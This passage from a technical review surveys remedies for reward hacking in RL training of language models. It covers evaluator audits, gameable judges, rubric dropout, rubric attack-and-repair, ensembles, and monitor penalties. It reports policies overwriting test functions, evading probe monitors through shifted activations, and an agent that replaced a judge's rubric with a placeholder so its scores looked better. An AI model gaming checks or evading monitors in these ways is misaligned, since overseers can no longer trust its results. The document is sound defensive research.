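Developers may also want to check during training whether the evaluator is still accurate. Cieślak and Łubiński show that one natural check rates a perfect evaluator lower as the policy improves. The problem arises when success has several requirements and each has its own evaluator.

In their school maths task, for example, success meant a correct answer in the right format. Suppose a developer tests the format evaluator on fresh answers from the policy but uses overall success as the gold label. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the evaluator scores a random successful answer above a random failed one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

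Now take a perfect format evaluator, which scores 1 if the format is right and 0 if it is wrong. Every successful answer has the right format and scores 1. Let $q$ be the share of failed answers that also have the right format and fail only because they are incorrect. There are two cases:

- With probability $1-q$, the failed answer has the wrong format and scores 0. The successful answer ranks higher, which counts as 1.
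- With probability $q$, the failed answer has the right format and scores 1. The two answers tie, which counts as ½.

The AUC is therefore

$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\times 1 + q\times\tfrac12 = 1 - \frac{q}{2}.$$

Before training, most failed answers had the wrong format. DPO then taught the policy the format almost completely, so nearly all the remaining failures were incorrect answers in the right format:

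| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the right format | 42% | 98% |
| Fully successful answers | 30% | 65% |
| Share of failures in the right format, $q$ | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| AUC of a perfect format evaluator | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| AUC of the trained format evaluator | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Trained evaluator's AUC when all failures have the wrong format | 0.997 | 0.995 |

The trained evaluator still detects a wrong format almost perfectly, as the last row shows. Its overall success score has fallen enough to make it seem almost useless because the policy now makes few of the mistakes that the evaluator is supposed to catch.

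The audit can even prefer a worse evaluator. For an imperfect evaluator, the formula becomes

$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}},$$

where $A_{\text{own}}$ measures how well it ranks successes above failures of its own requirement, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ how well it ranks them above failures of the other requirement only. In the engine design task, a trained feasibility evaluator had values of 0.966 and 0.519, while a perfect one has 1 and 0.5. The imperfect evaluator gains a little because its score happens to carry some information about the engine's mass. Once $q$ exceeds 0.64, that small gain outweighs its mistakes about feasibility. At the measured $q$ of 0.97, the audit gave the imperfect evaluator 0.532 and the perfect one 0.515.

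A falling AUC can also mean that the evaluator is failing, and the AUC alone isn't enough to tell this case from the harmless one. In another of Cieślak and Łubiński's experiments, a program generated engine designs that the evaluator rated as almost certain to be feasible, but only 1.8% of them were.

### Refreshing an evaluator on the wrong evidence

A developer who sees the AUC fall may retrain the evaluator on the policy's latest answers, but this can make the evaluator worse. If the new labels record overall success, the format evaluator learns to reject well-formatted answers that are incorrect. Even if the labels correctly record the format, the new data may contain almost no format failures, and the evaluator can lose its ability to recognise them.

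Cieślak and Łubiński tested both effects on the task of designing programs that process heart signals. The evaluator had to determine whether a program was valid and would run within limits on time and memory. They used answers from two language models, Llama and Phi, and two types of small evaluator, a neural network and a set of decision trees. This table gives each evaluator's AUC for its own requirement, measured on answers from before DPO:

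| Data for retraining | Llama, network | Llama, trees | Phi, network | Phi, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New answers, labelled for overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| New answers, labelled for this requirement | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| The same, plus answers from the original policy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Labels for overall success did harm in all four cases. Correct labels prevented most of the harm, but one evaluator still dropped to 0.765 because the new answers included too few that failed its requirement. Adding answers from the original policy, which failed the requirement more often, fixed this.

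The damage also affected decisions. Cieślak and Łubiński simulated a developer who retrains on overall success whenever the audit's AUC falls by at least 0.05. This rule triggered retraining in all four cases, although every evaluator was still perfect at its own task. When the retrained evaluators helped pick the best of 16 programs, the share of picks that broke the limits rose from 14.8% to 17.9%. Most of the original 14.8% was unavoidable because some groups contained no acceptable program.

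The fix is to test each evaluator against labels for its own requirement, on a set that includes enough failures, and to keep such failures in any retraining data. Adding data at random doesn't achieve this. In a test on short texts labelled for emotion, an evaluator trained on only eight failures of its requirement had an AUC of 0.545. Adding 80 random examples raised it to 0.550, while adding 80 chosen failures raised it to 0.606.

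Collecting those failures from the current policy takes more labelling as the policy improves. When $q$ is 0.96, only one failed answer in 25 fails the format requirement, so collecting 100 of them requires labelling about 2,500 failed answers. Saving failures from earlier checkpoints takes much less work, but old failures may be easier or harder to recognise than new ones. In one case, an evaluator's $A_{\text{own}}$ was 0.965 on familiar answers and 0.821 on answers from a different distribution, so the saved set needs fresh examples whenever the policy starts failing in a new way.

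Cieślak and Łubiński used small evaluators in these experiments. They did not retrain a large language model judge or continue reinforcement learning with a retrained evaluator. The formula doesn't depend on the evaluator's size, and it also applies to a rubric judge if a developer checks the judge's marks on one criterion against a verdict on the whole answer.

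## Making evaluators harder to game

A developer who knows a trick that policies use to fool a judge can add examples of it to the judge's training data, instead of retraining the judge on the policy's latest outputs.

### Training a judge to reject empty answers

After stock opening phrases ruined one of their training runs, Zhao and colleagues trained judges to reject them. They began with 160,000 answers that a larger model had marked right or wrong against references. For 20,000 randomly chosen questions from this set, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution and kept only its first sentence. Such a sentence typically introduces the task, such as finding two sets and their intersection, without solving any of it. They labelled all 20,000 sentences wrong and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the combined data. They call the resulting judges Master-RMs.

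The table shows results for the judge with 7 billion parameters. The test used the same ten contentless responses as before, none of which appears in the new training data.

| Training data | Contentless responses accepted, on average | Highest rate for one response on one dataset | Kappa with people | Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 80.2% |
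| 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 82.5% |
| The same, plus 20,000 first sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 84.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement in the average, and the extra examples mainly removed the worst cases. The extra examples did not make the judge too strict, since its accuracy on ordinary answers held up. But fine-tuning alone does not guarantee that a judge will be hard to game. General-Verifier, another judge built for this purpose, accepted a single blank space as a correct answer to 67% of the problems in MATH.

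The test responses closely resemble the training examples, so the near-zero rates are weak evidence that the evaluator resists other tricks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that phrases near the end of an answer, such as those that signal self-checking, also need study. A policy may also switch to another trick, as one did when Lyu and colleagues blocked an exploit with a rule.

### Larger judges and judges that only give a verdict

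A more capable judge usually slows gaming down. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3 4B on programming problems where its code could overwrite the tests, and used a judge to detect this kind of cheating. More capable judges lost less accuracy between a check before training and the last 20 training steps. But size doesn't remove the problem, since the 14-billion-parameter judge in Zhou's study still accepted 77% of the wrong answers that a policy had learned to write for a smaller one.

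Evidence conflicts on whether judges should reason in writing before giving a verdict. Raychev and colleagues found that judges that give only a verdict usually trained better story writers than judges that reason first. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite for fine-tuned judges with 1.7 billion parameters. Policies trained with verdict-only judges gained training reward faster, but their gold scores peaked lower than those of policies trained with reasoning judges and then fell further, to a very low level.

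The choice of gold judge may explain some of this. Raychev and colleagues used a verdict-only gold judge, while the other study used gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model. In each study, the judges that did better worked the same way as the gold judge. In one experiment by Wong and colleagues, reasoning improved the accuracy of Qwen3 235B at the end of training but reduced that of another large model, GLM 5.1. Verdict-only judging takes much less computation, so it is worth trying, but a developer should compare both versions against a gold label from a different kind of source.

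### Making the judge solve the problem first

Zhou's remedy for plausible wrong answers is to hide the policy's answer from the judge, because seeing it influences, or anchors, the judge's verdict. For this de-anchored reward, the judge solves the problem itself, as it did in Zhou's test before training, and a program gives a reward only if its final answer exactly matches the policy's.

A wrong answer can now earn a reward only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. The false positive rate therefore cannot exceed the judge's own error rate:

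$$\text{FPR} \le 1 - s,$$

where $s$ is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. Zhou's 4-billion-parameter judge solved about 93% of the problems, so the limit was 7%. The real rate was lower because two solvers that are both wrong often give different wrong answers.

Zhou then repeated the DPO experiment with this de-anchored reward. Across three random seeds and two rounds of training, the reward marked none of about 380 wrong answers as correct, which puts a 95% upper bound of 1% on its false positive rate. On the same questions, the ordinary judge's false positive rate rose from 65% to 89%. The de-anchored reward also prevented score inflation in all three runs with a Gemma policy. It did not make the policy noticeably more accurate.

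A judge can be allowed to see the policy's answer as long as it writes down its own before comparing the two. On 128 questions, a judge required to do this accepted 1.2% of wrong answers. When it was only told to recompute the solution and reject if uncertain, it still accepted 71.9%, so its supposedly independent solution evidently still depended on the answer it was checking.

In effect, the judge writes its own reference answer. One solution can be used to score every answer to a prompt, so the method may take fewer judge calls than ordinary scoring under GRPO. But when the judge's solution is wrong, training rewards answers that share its mistake and rejects correct ones.

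Weak judges can get worse results when they commit to a solution before grading. In Zhou's best-of-16 coding test, doing so widened the gap between the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's pass rate and the true one from 59 points to 64, because most of the judge's own programs were wrong. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, the gap narrowed from 38 points to 23. The bound also assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the policy's, which is doubtful when both are copies of one model. And exact matching needs a short final answer, so the method doesn't extend to essays or medical advice.

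### Criteria for what an answer must not contain

For open-ended tasks, developers more often try to repair the rubric. An obvious first step is to add criteria for what a response must not contain, since about 90% of the weight in typical rubrics rewards including something. The results so far are weak. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing negative criteria made no difference, and Ryu and colleagues found that giving them larger weights barely helped. RIFL, a method cited in *Rubric Dropout*, adds a fixed set of criteria against known failures, but someone has to write and update that set.

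Ryu and colleagues' check of every sentence worked much better, but it needs many more judgments per answer.

### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

Rubric dropout, a method from August 2026, ignores a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each training step, without changing the criteria themselves. The reward is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that the answer meets. All answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still marks the full rubric in one call, so dropout needs no extra calls.

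The researchers trained Qwen3 models for 600 steps on the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the gold score on separate benchmarks, whose rubrics did not appear in training. These are the results for the policy with 8 billion parameters:

| Prompts | Criteria dropped | Best gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
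| Medical | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline in gold score but did not stop it. On science prompts, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half of the criteria dropped. The best checkpoint of the science run without dropout scored ten points higher than the average late in the dropout run. A developer who can find the peak therefore gains more by stopping there than by using dropout. Dropout is more useful when there are too few gold labels to locate the peak.

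Almost every figure comes from a single run. For the 4-billion-parameter policy on medical prompts, the late average with 50% dropout was 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The medical gains could therefore easily be chance, though the seven-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance.

How dropout works is also uncertain. On average it shrinks every answer's lead over its group by the same factor, and GRPO's rescaling then removes that factor. But the noise from dropout differs between answers. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points of criterion weight, one through a single criterion worth 4 and the other through four criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second of 1. Training may therefore reinforce a broad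 improvement more steadily than a trick that satisfies one criterion. The researchers treat this as an intuition rather than an established explanation.

Dropout works less well when some criteria are near-duplicates. If three criteria ask for the same thing in different words, and each is dropped independently half the time, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so the whole request is removed half the time. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six reported comparisons, but in the one setting with an earlier pair of runs, ordinary dropout did better in that pair.

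Dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, presumably because too little of the rubric remained. Concentrating the reward on the criteria that best separated the answers also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because those are the criteria the policy is learning to game.

### Attacking the rubric before training

A rubric with a hole in it remains faulty however a developer samples its criteria. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for such holes before training starts. Their system, RubricArmor, alternates between attack and repair:

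1. An attacker model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but fail the task, and describes the defect.
2. A verifier checks that the answer really gets full marks. A quality judge that cannot see the rubric checks that the defect is real and serious.
3. A repair model revises the rubric.
4. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer model approves the change.

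In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer named Paris. The attacker's answer named Paris but placed it in Asia. The repaired rubric also checks where the answer places the city. The loop of attack and repair runs for up to seven rounds and ends early after three rounds without an accepted revision.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs with known preferences. Rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt picked the better answer 70.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing a full answer, so writing out the bad answer helps. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer, with the average number of criteria on one benchmark rising from 4.4 to 4.7.

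They then trained three policies with GRPO on rubrics for 2,000 real user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 28.9% before training to 30.2% with one-attempt rubrics and 33.6% with RubricArmor.

These scores suggest better training, but they don't directly measure gaming. The experiment did not track a training score against a gold score to see whether they diverged. GPT-4.1 graded the benchmarks and its smaller relative, GPT-4.1-mini, supplied the training scores, so the two could share biases. The attacker, quality judge and repair model were all the same language model, so a defect it cannot recognise will survive every round.

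Other methods revise rubrics during training. One compares the policy's answers with reference answers and turns the differences into new criteria. Another trains a rubric writer alongside the policy. Both can respond to faults that nobody predicted, but Yang and colleagues point out that they do so only after the policy has produced them. A changing rubric also makes the training score harder to interpret, because a drop may only reflect stricter criteria. The developer needs a fixed rubric or gold label to compare checkpoints.

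### Why several judges share the same weakness

Averaging several judges or reward models should help if each makes different mistakes. How much it helps depends on how closely their errors agree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the effective number of judges:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

$J$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. If $\rho$ is 0.5, five judges reduce error variance only as much as 1.7 independent judges would. At that correlation, a hundred judges are equivalent to 1.98 independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than two independent ones.

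Optimisation can quickly cancel that benefit. Afrin and Shihab prove an upper bound on how much an ensemble can overrate the answer it picks from $K$ candidates. The part of the bound that comes from the judges' errors grows with $\sqrt{\log K}$, provided extreme errors are rare enough. Going from one judge to the five above lowers this part by 23%, but choosing from 148 candidates instead of 16 raises it by 34%.

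Disagreement among the judges does not reveal errors they all share. If every judge gives a flattering answer one extra point, the average rises by a point and the spread stays the same. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone cannot distinguish such an error from a real difference in quality, so detecting it requires a signal from outside the ensemble.

Zhou measured how much the errors of judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families overlap. Before training, all three accepted the same wrong answer 44% of the time, compared with the 24% expected if their errors were independent. Zhou then trained the policy with a reward that required all three to agree. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, with no gain in true accuracy. The policy had learned to exploit weaknesses the judges shared, and a larger Qwen judge that wasn't used in training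 went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to accepting 85%.

Averaging evaluators did not prevent gaming either in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026). The reward was the mean log-probability that four models, including the policy itself, assigned to "Yes". The reward curve was smoother than with a single evaluator, and accuracy on school maths rose at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

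Earlier studies found that ensembles often reduce over-optimisation, so they are still useful against errors specific to one judge. Afrin and Shihab cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles worked better when the reward models already differed before fine-tuning than when they differed only in their fine-tuning. Adding a different kind of evidence, such as a test suite or a judge that solves the problem first, should help more than adding another judge that rates how good the answer looks.

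### Fixed checks that can overrule a judge

Huang and colleagues' hybrid let the judge overturn the checker's rejections, and one policy learned to exploit this. The reverse arrangement gives the checker a veto, so the judge evaluates only answers that pass a set of fixed checks.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such a system on contract review and code assessment. The system optimises prompts instead of a model's parameters, but the pressure on the judge is similar. A language model proposes a change to a prompt. The system applies the change only if it passes every mechanical check and a judge approves it, then keeps it only if the measured pass rate has not fallen.

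One failure in an early prototype shows why the checks matter. A model that had to improve the instructions for a judge rating software from 1 to 5 replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without ratings, and the evaluation program silently recorded a 3 for each missing one. Since 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken prompt. In other cases, agents scored 100% by reading stored answers, while their true success rate was 68%.

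These lessons are easy to apply to preference training. An evaluation program should never give a passable score when a verdict is missing. It should give zero, without consulting a judge, to answers that have no final result or contain only symbols. Code written by the policy should run where it cannot access the tests or the reference answers. Wahi also includes test cases that no agent can pass honestly, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating.

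Fixed checks catch only the exploits someone has described, and a policy can switch to others. A check that is too strict also rejects good answers regardless of their other scores, so developers should give veto power only to checks for conditions that every acceptable answer meets.

### Penalising flagged answers or discarding them

A developer with an imperfect monitor for a particular form of cheating can either reduce the reward for flagged answers or exclude them from the update. *Steering RL Training* compares the two options on programming problems. According to the prompt, a function called `run_tests()` would check the solution, but a loophole let the policy define that function itself. Without intervention, Qwen3 4B ended up cheating on 79% of the test problems.

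The penalty cancelled the reward for a correct solution. Suppose a group of eight contains one correct program, one cheat and six ordinary failures. After the penalty, the cheat scores the same as the failures and gets an advantage of −0.38, so training discourages it. If the developer discards the cheat instead, it has no effect on the policy.

With a perfect monitor, penalties kept cheating at about 0%, and discarding kept it at 0.9%. With discarding, however, it became more common for the policy to solve the problem correctly but also rewrite the test function. Across all the monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four runs with discarding and one with penalties. When the monitor raised false alarms, penalties harmed honest work more than discarding did. At equal monitor accuracy, policies trained with discarding solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems.

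Discarding too many answers leaves a small batch, in which one cheat that the monitor misses has a large effect. A penalty is too small if cheats, including those the monitor misses, still score higher on average than answers overall.

The experiment had only three runs per setting. In the later study by Wong and colleagues, which had ten, most runs still learned to cheat when the penalty was triggered by a judge or a probe (a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations). The earlier study's probe, which kept cheating near zero, was trained on examples of the same loophole, while the later study trained its probe on other kinds of data and its policy for twice as many steps.

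Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by flipping correct verdicts at random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy. As with rule-based checkers, mistakes that followed a pattern did more harm than random ones. Policies monitored by the judge more often added an explanation after the cheating code (in 29% of cheats, compared with 5% without a monitor) or printed reassuring test results (21%, compared with 5%).

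A probe trained on cheats from three earlier runs prevented cheating completely when the researchers repeated those runs. It also suppressed cheating in seven new runs, but in those the policy's activations shifted in a way that lowered the probe's score. The researchers conclude that frequent or heavy penalties suppress cheating but also increase the pressure to evade the monitor. They applied these lessons to medical chat and biography writing, and in some cases reduced cheating to its level before training.

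### Limiting the optimisation

The remaining remedies limit how far the policy can exploit the evaluator, without changing the evaluator itself. A KL penalty reduces the reward as the policy moves away from the reference model. For one answer, the penalty is a coefficient times the rise in the answer's log-probability. If a policy goes from writing a lone brace in one of every 100,000 answers to writing it in half of them, the log-probability rises by 10.8. With a coefficient of 0.001, the value that Yang and colleagues used, the penalty is about 0.01, which is trivial compared with a reward of 1. A coefficient of 0.1 would cancel the reward, but it would equally penalize a correct method that had been just as rare.

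Evidence suggests that KL penalties don't prevent gaming. Wong and colleagues used one in every run, and policies still learned to cheat. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

The rubric dropout results give early stopping itself better support. But it needs a reliable signal for when to stop, and it gives up whatever the policy could still have learned from a better evaluator.

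Reward clipping caps the score so that one extreme value cannot dominate. It has no effect on verdicts of 0 or 1, and GRPO undoes much of its effect on other scores. If a reward model scores three answers 2, 3 and 9, the top answer's advantage is 1.40. Capping scores at 4 reduces that only to 1.22, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which the cap also reduces. Clipping has more effect when several answers reach the cap, because they then tie and the most overrated one no longer gets a larger advantage than the others. A cap that is too low also hides real differences between good answers.

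Including easier problems in training reduces the incentive to cheat because honest attempts succeed more often. Wong and colleagues found that this reduced cheating both with and without a monitor. In their programming task, code that ran earned 0.5 points and passing the tests earned another 3, so an undetected cheat earned 3.5. An honest attempt earns 1.55 on average if the policy solves 35% of the problems, and 3.2 if it solves 90%. Some incentive to cheat remains, and the policy learns less from easy problems because most of its answers already pass. The same pattern appeared in Lyu and colleagues' runs, where exploits took hold only on hard problems.

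The remedies suit different symptoms, and several are cheap enough to combine:

| Symptom | Remedy | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts blank or generic answers | Reject them with a fixed check, and retrain the judge on similar examples | Little computation for the check and a fine-tuning run for the judge; new patterns can still pass |
| The judge accepts plausible wrong answers to problems with short solutions | Make the judge solve the problem first | One full solution per prompt, from a judge that can usually solve it |
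| A stronger judge rejects criteria that the training judge credits | Use the stronger judge in training, or try rubric dropout | A higher price per verdict for the judge; uncertain gains from dropout |
| A bad answer can get full marks on the rubric | Attack and repair the rubric before training | Several rounds of model calls per prompt |
| Answers grow longer while judges without the rubric rate them lower | Check every sentence for accuracy and relevance | Many more judgments per answer |
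| The policy exploits one judge's quirks | Add evaluators of a different kind | Extra calls for every answer; shared errors remain |
| A monitor can recognise the exploit | Penalise flagged answers if false alarms are rare, otherwise discard them | Slower learning of the real task; the policy may learn to evade the monitor |
| Exploits spread mainly on hard prompts | Mix in easier prompts | Less training on the problems that matter most |
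| The gold score falls while the training score rises | Stop and restore the best checkpoint | Regular gold labels, and no further progress until the evaluator improves |
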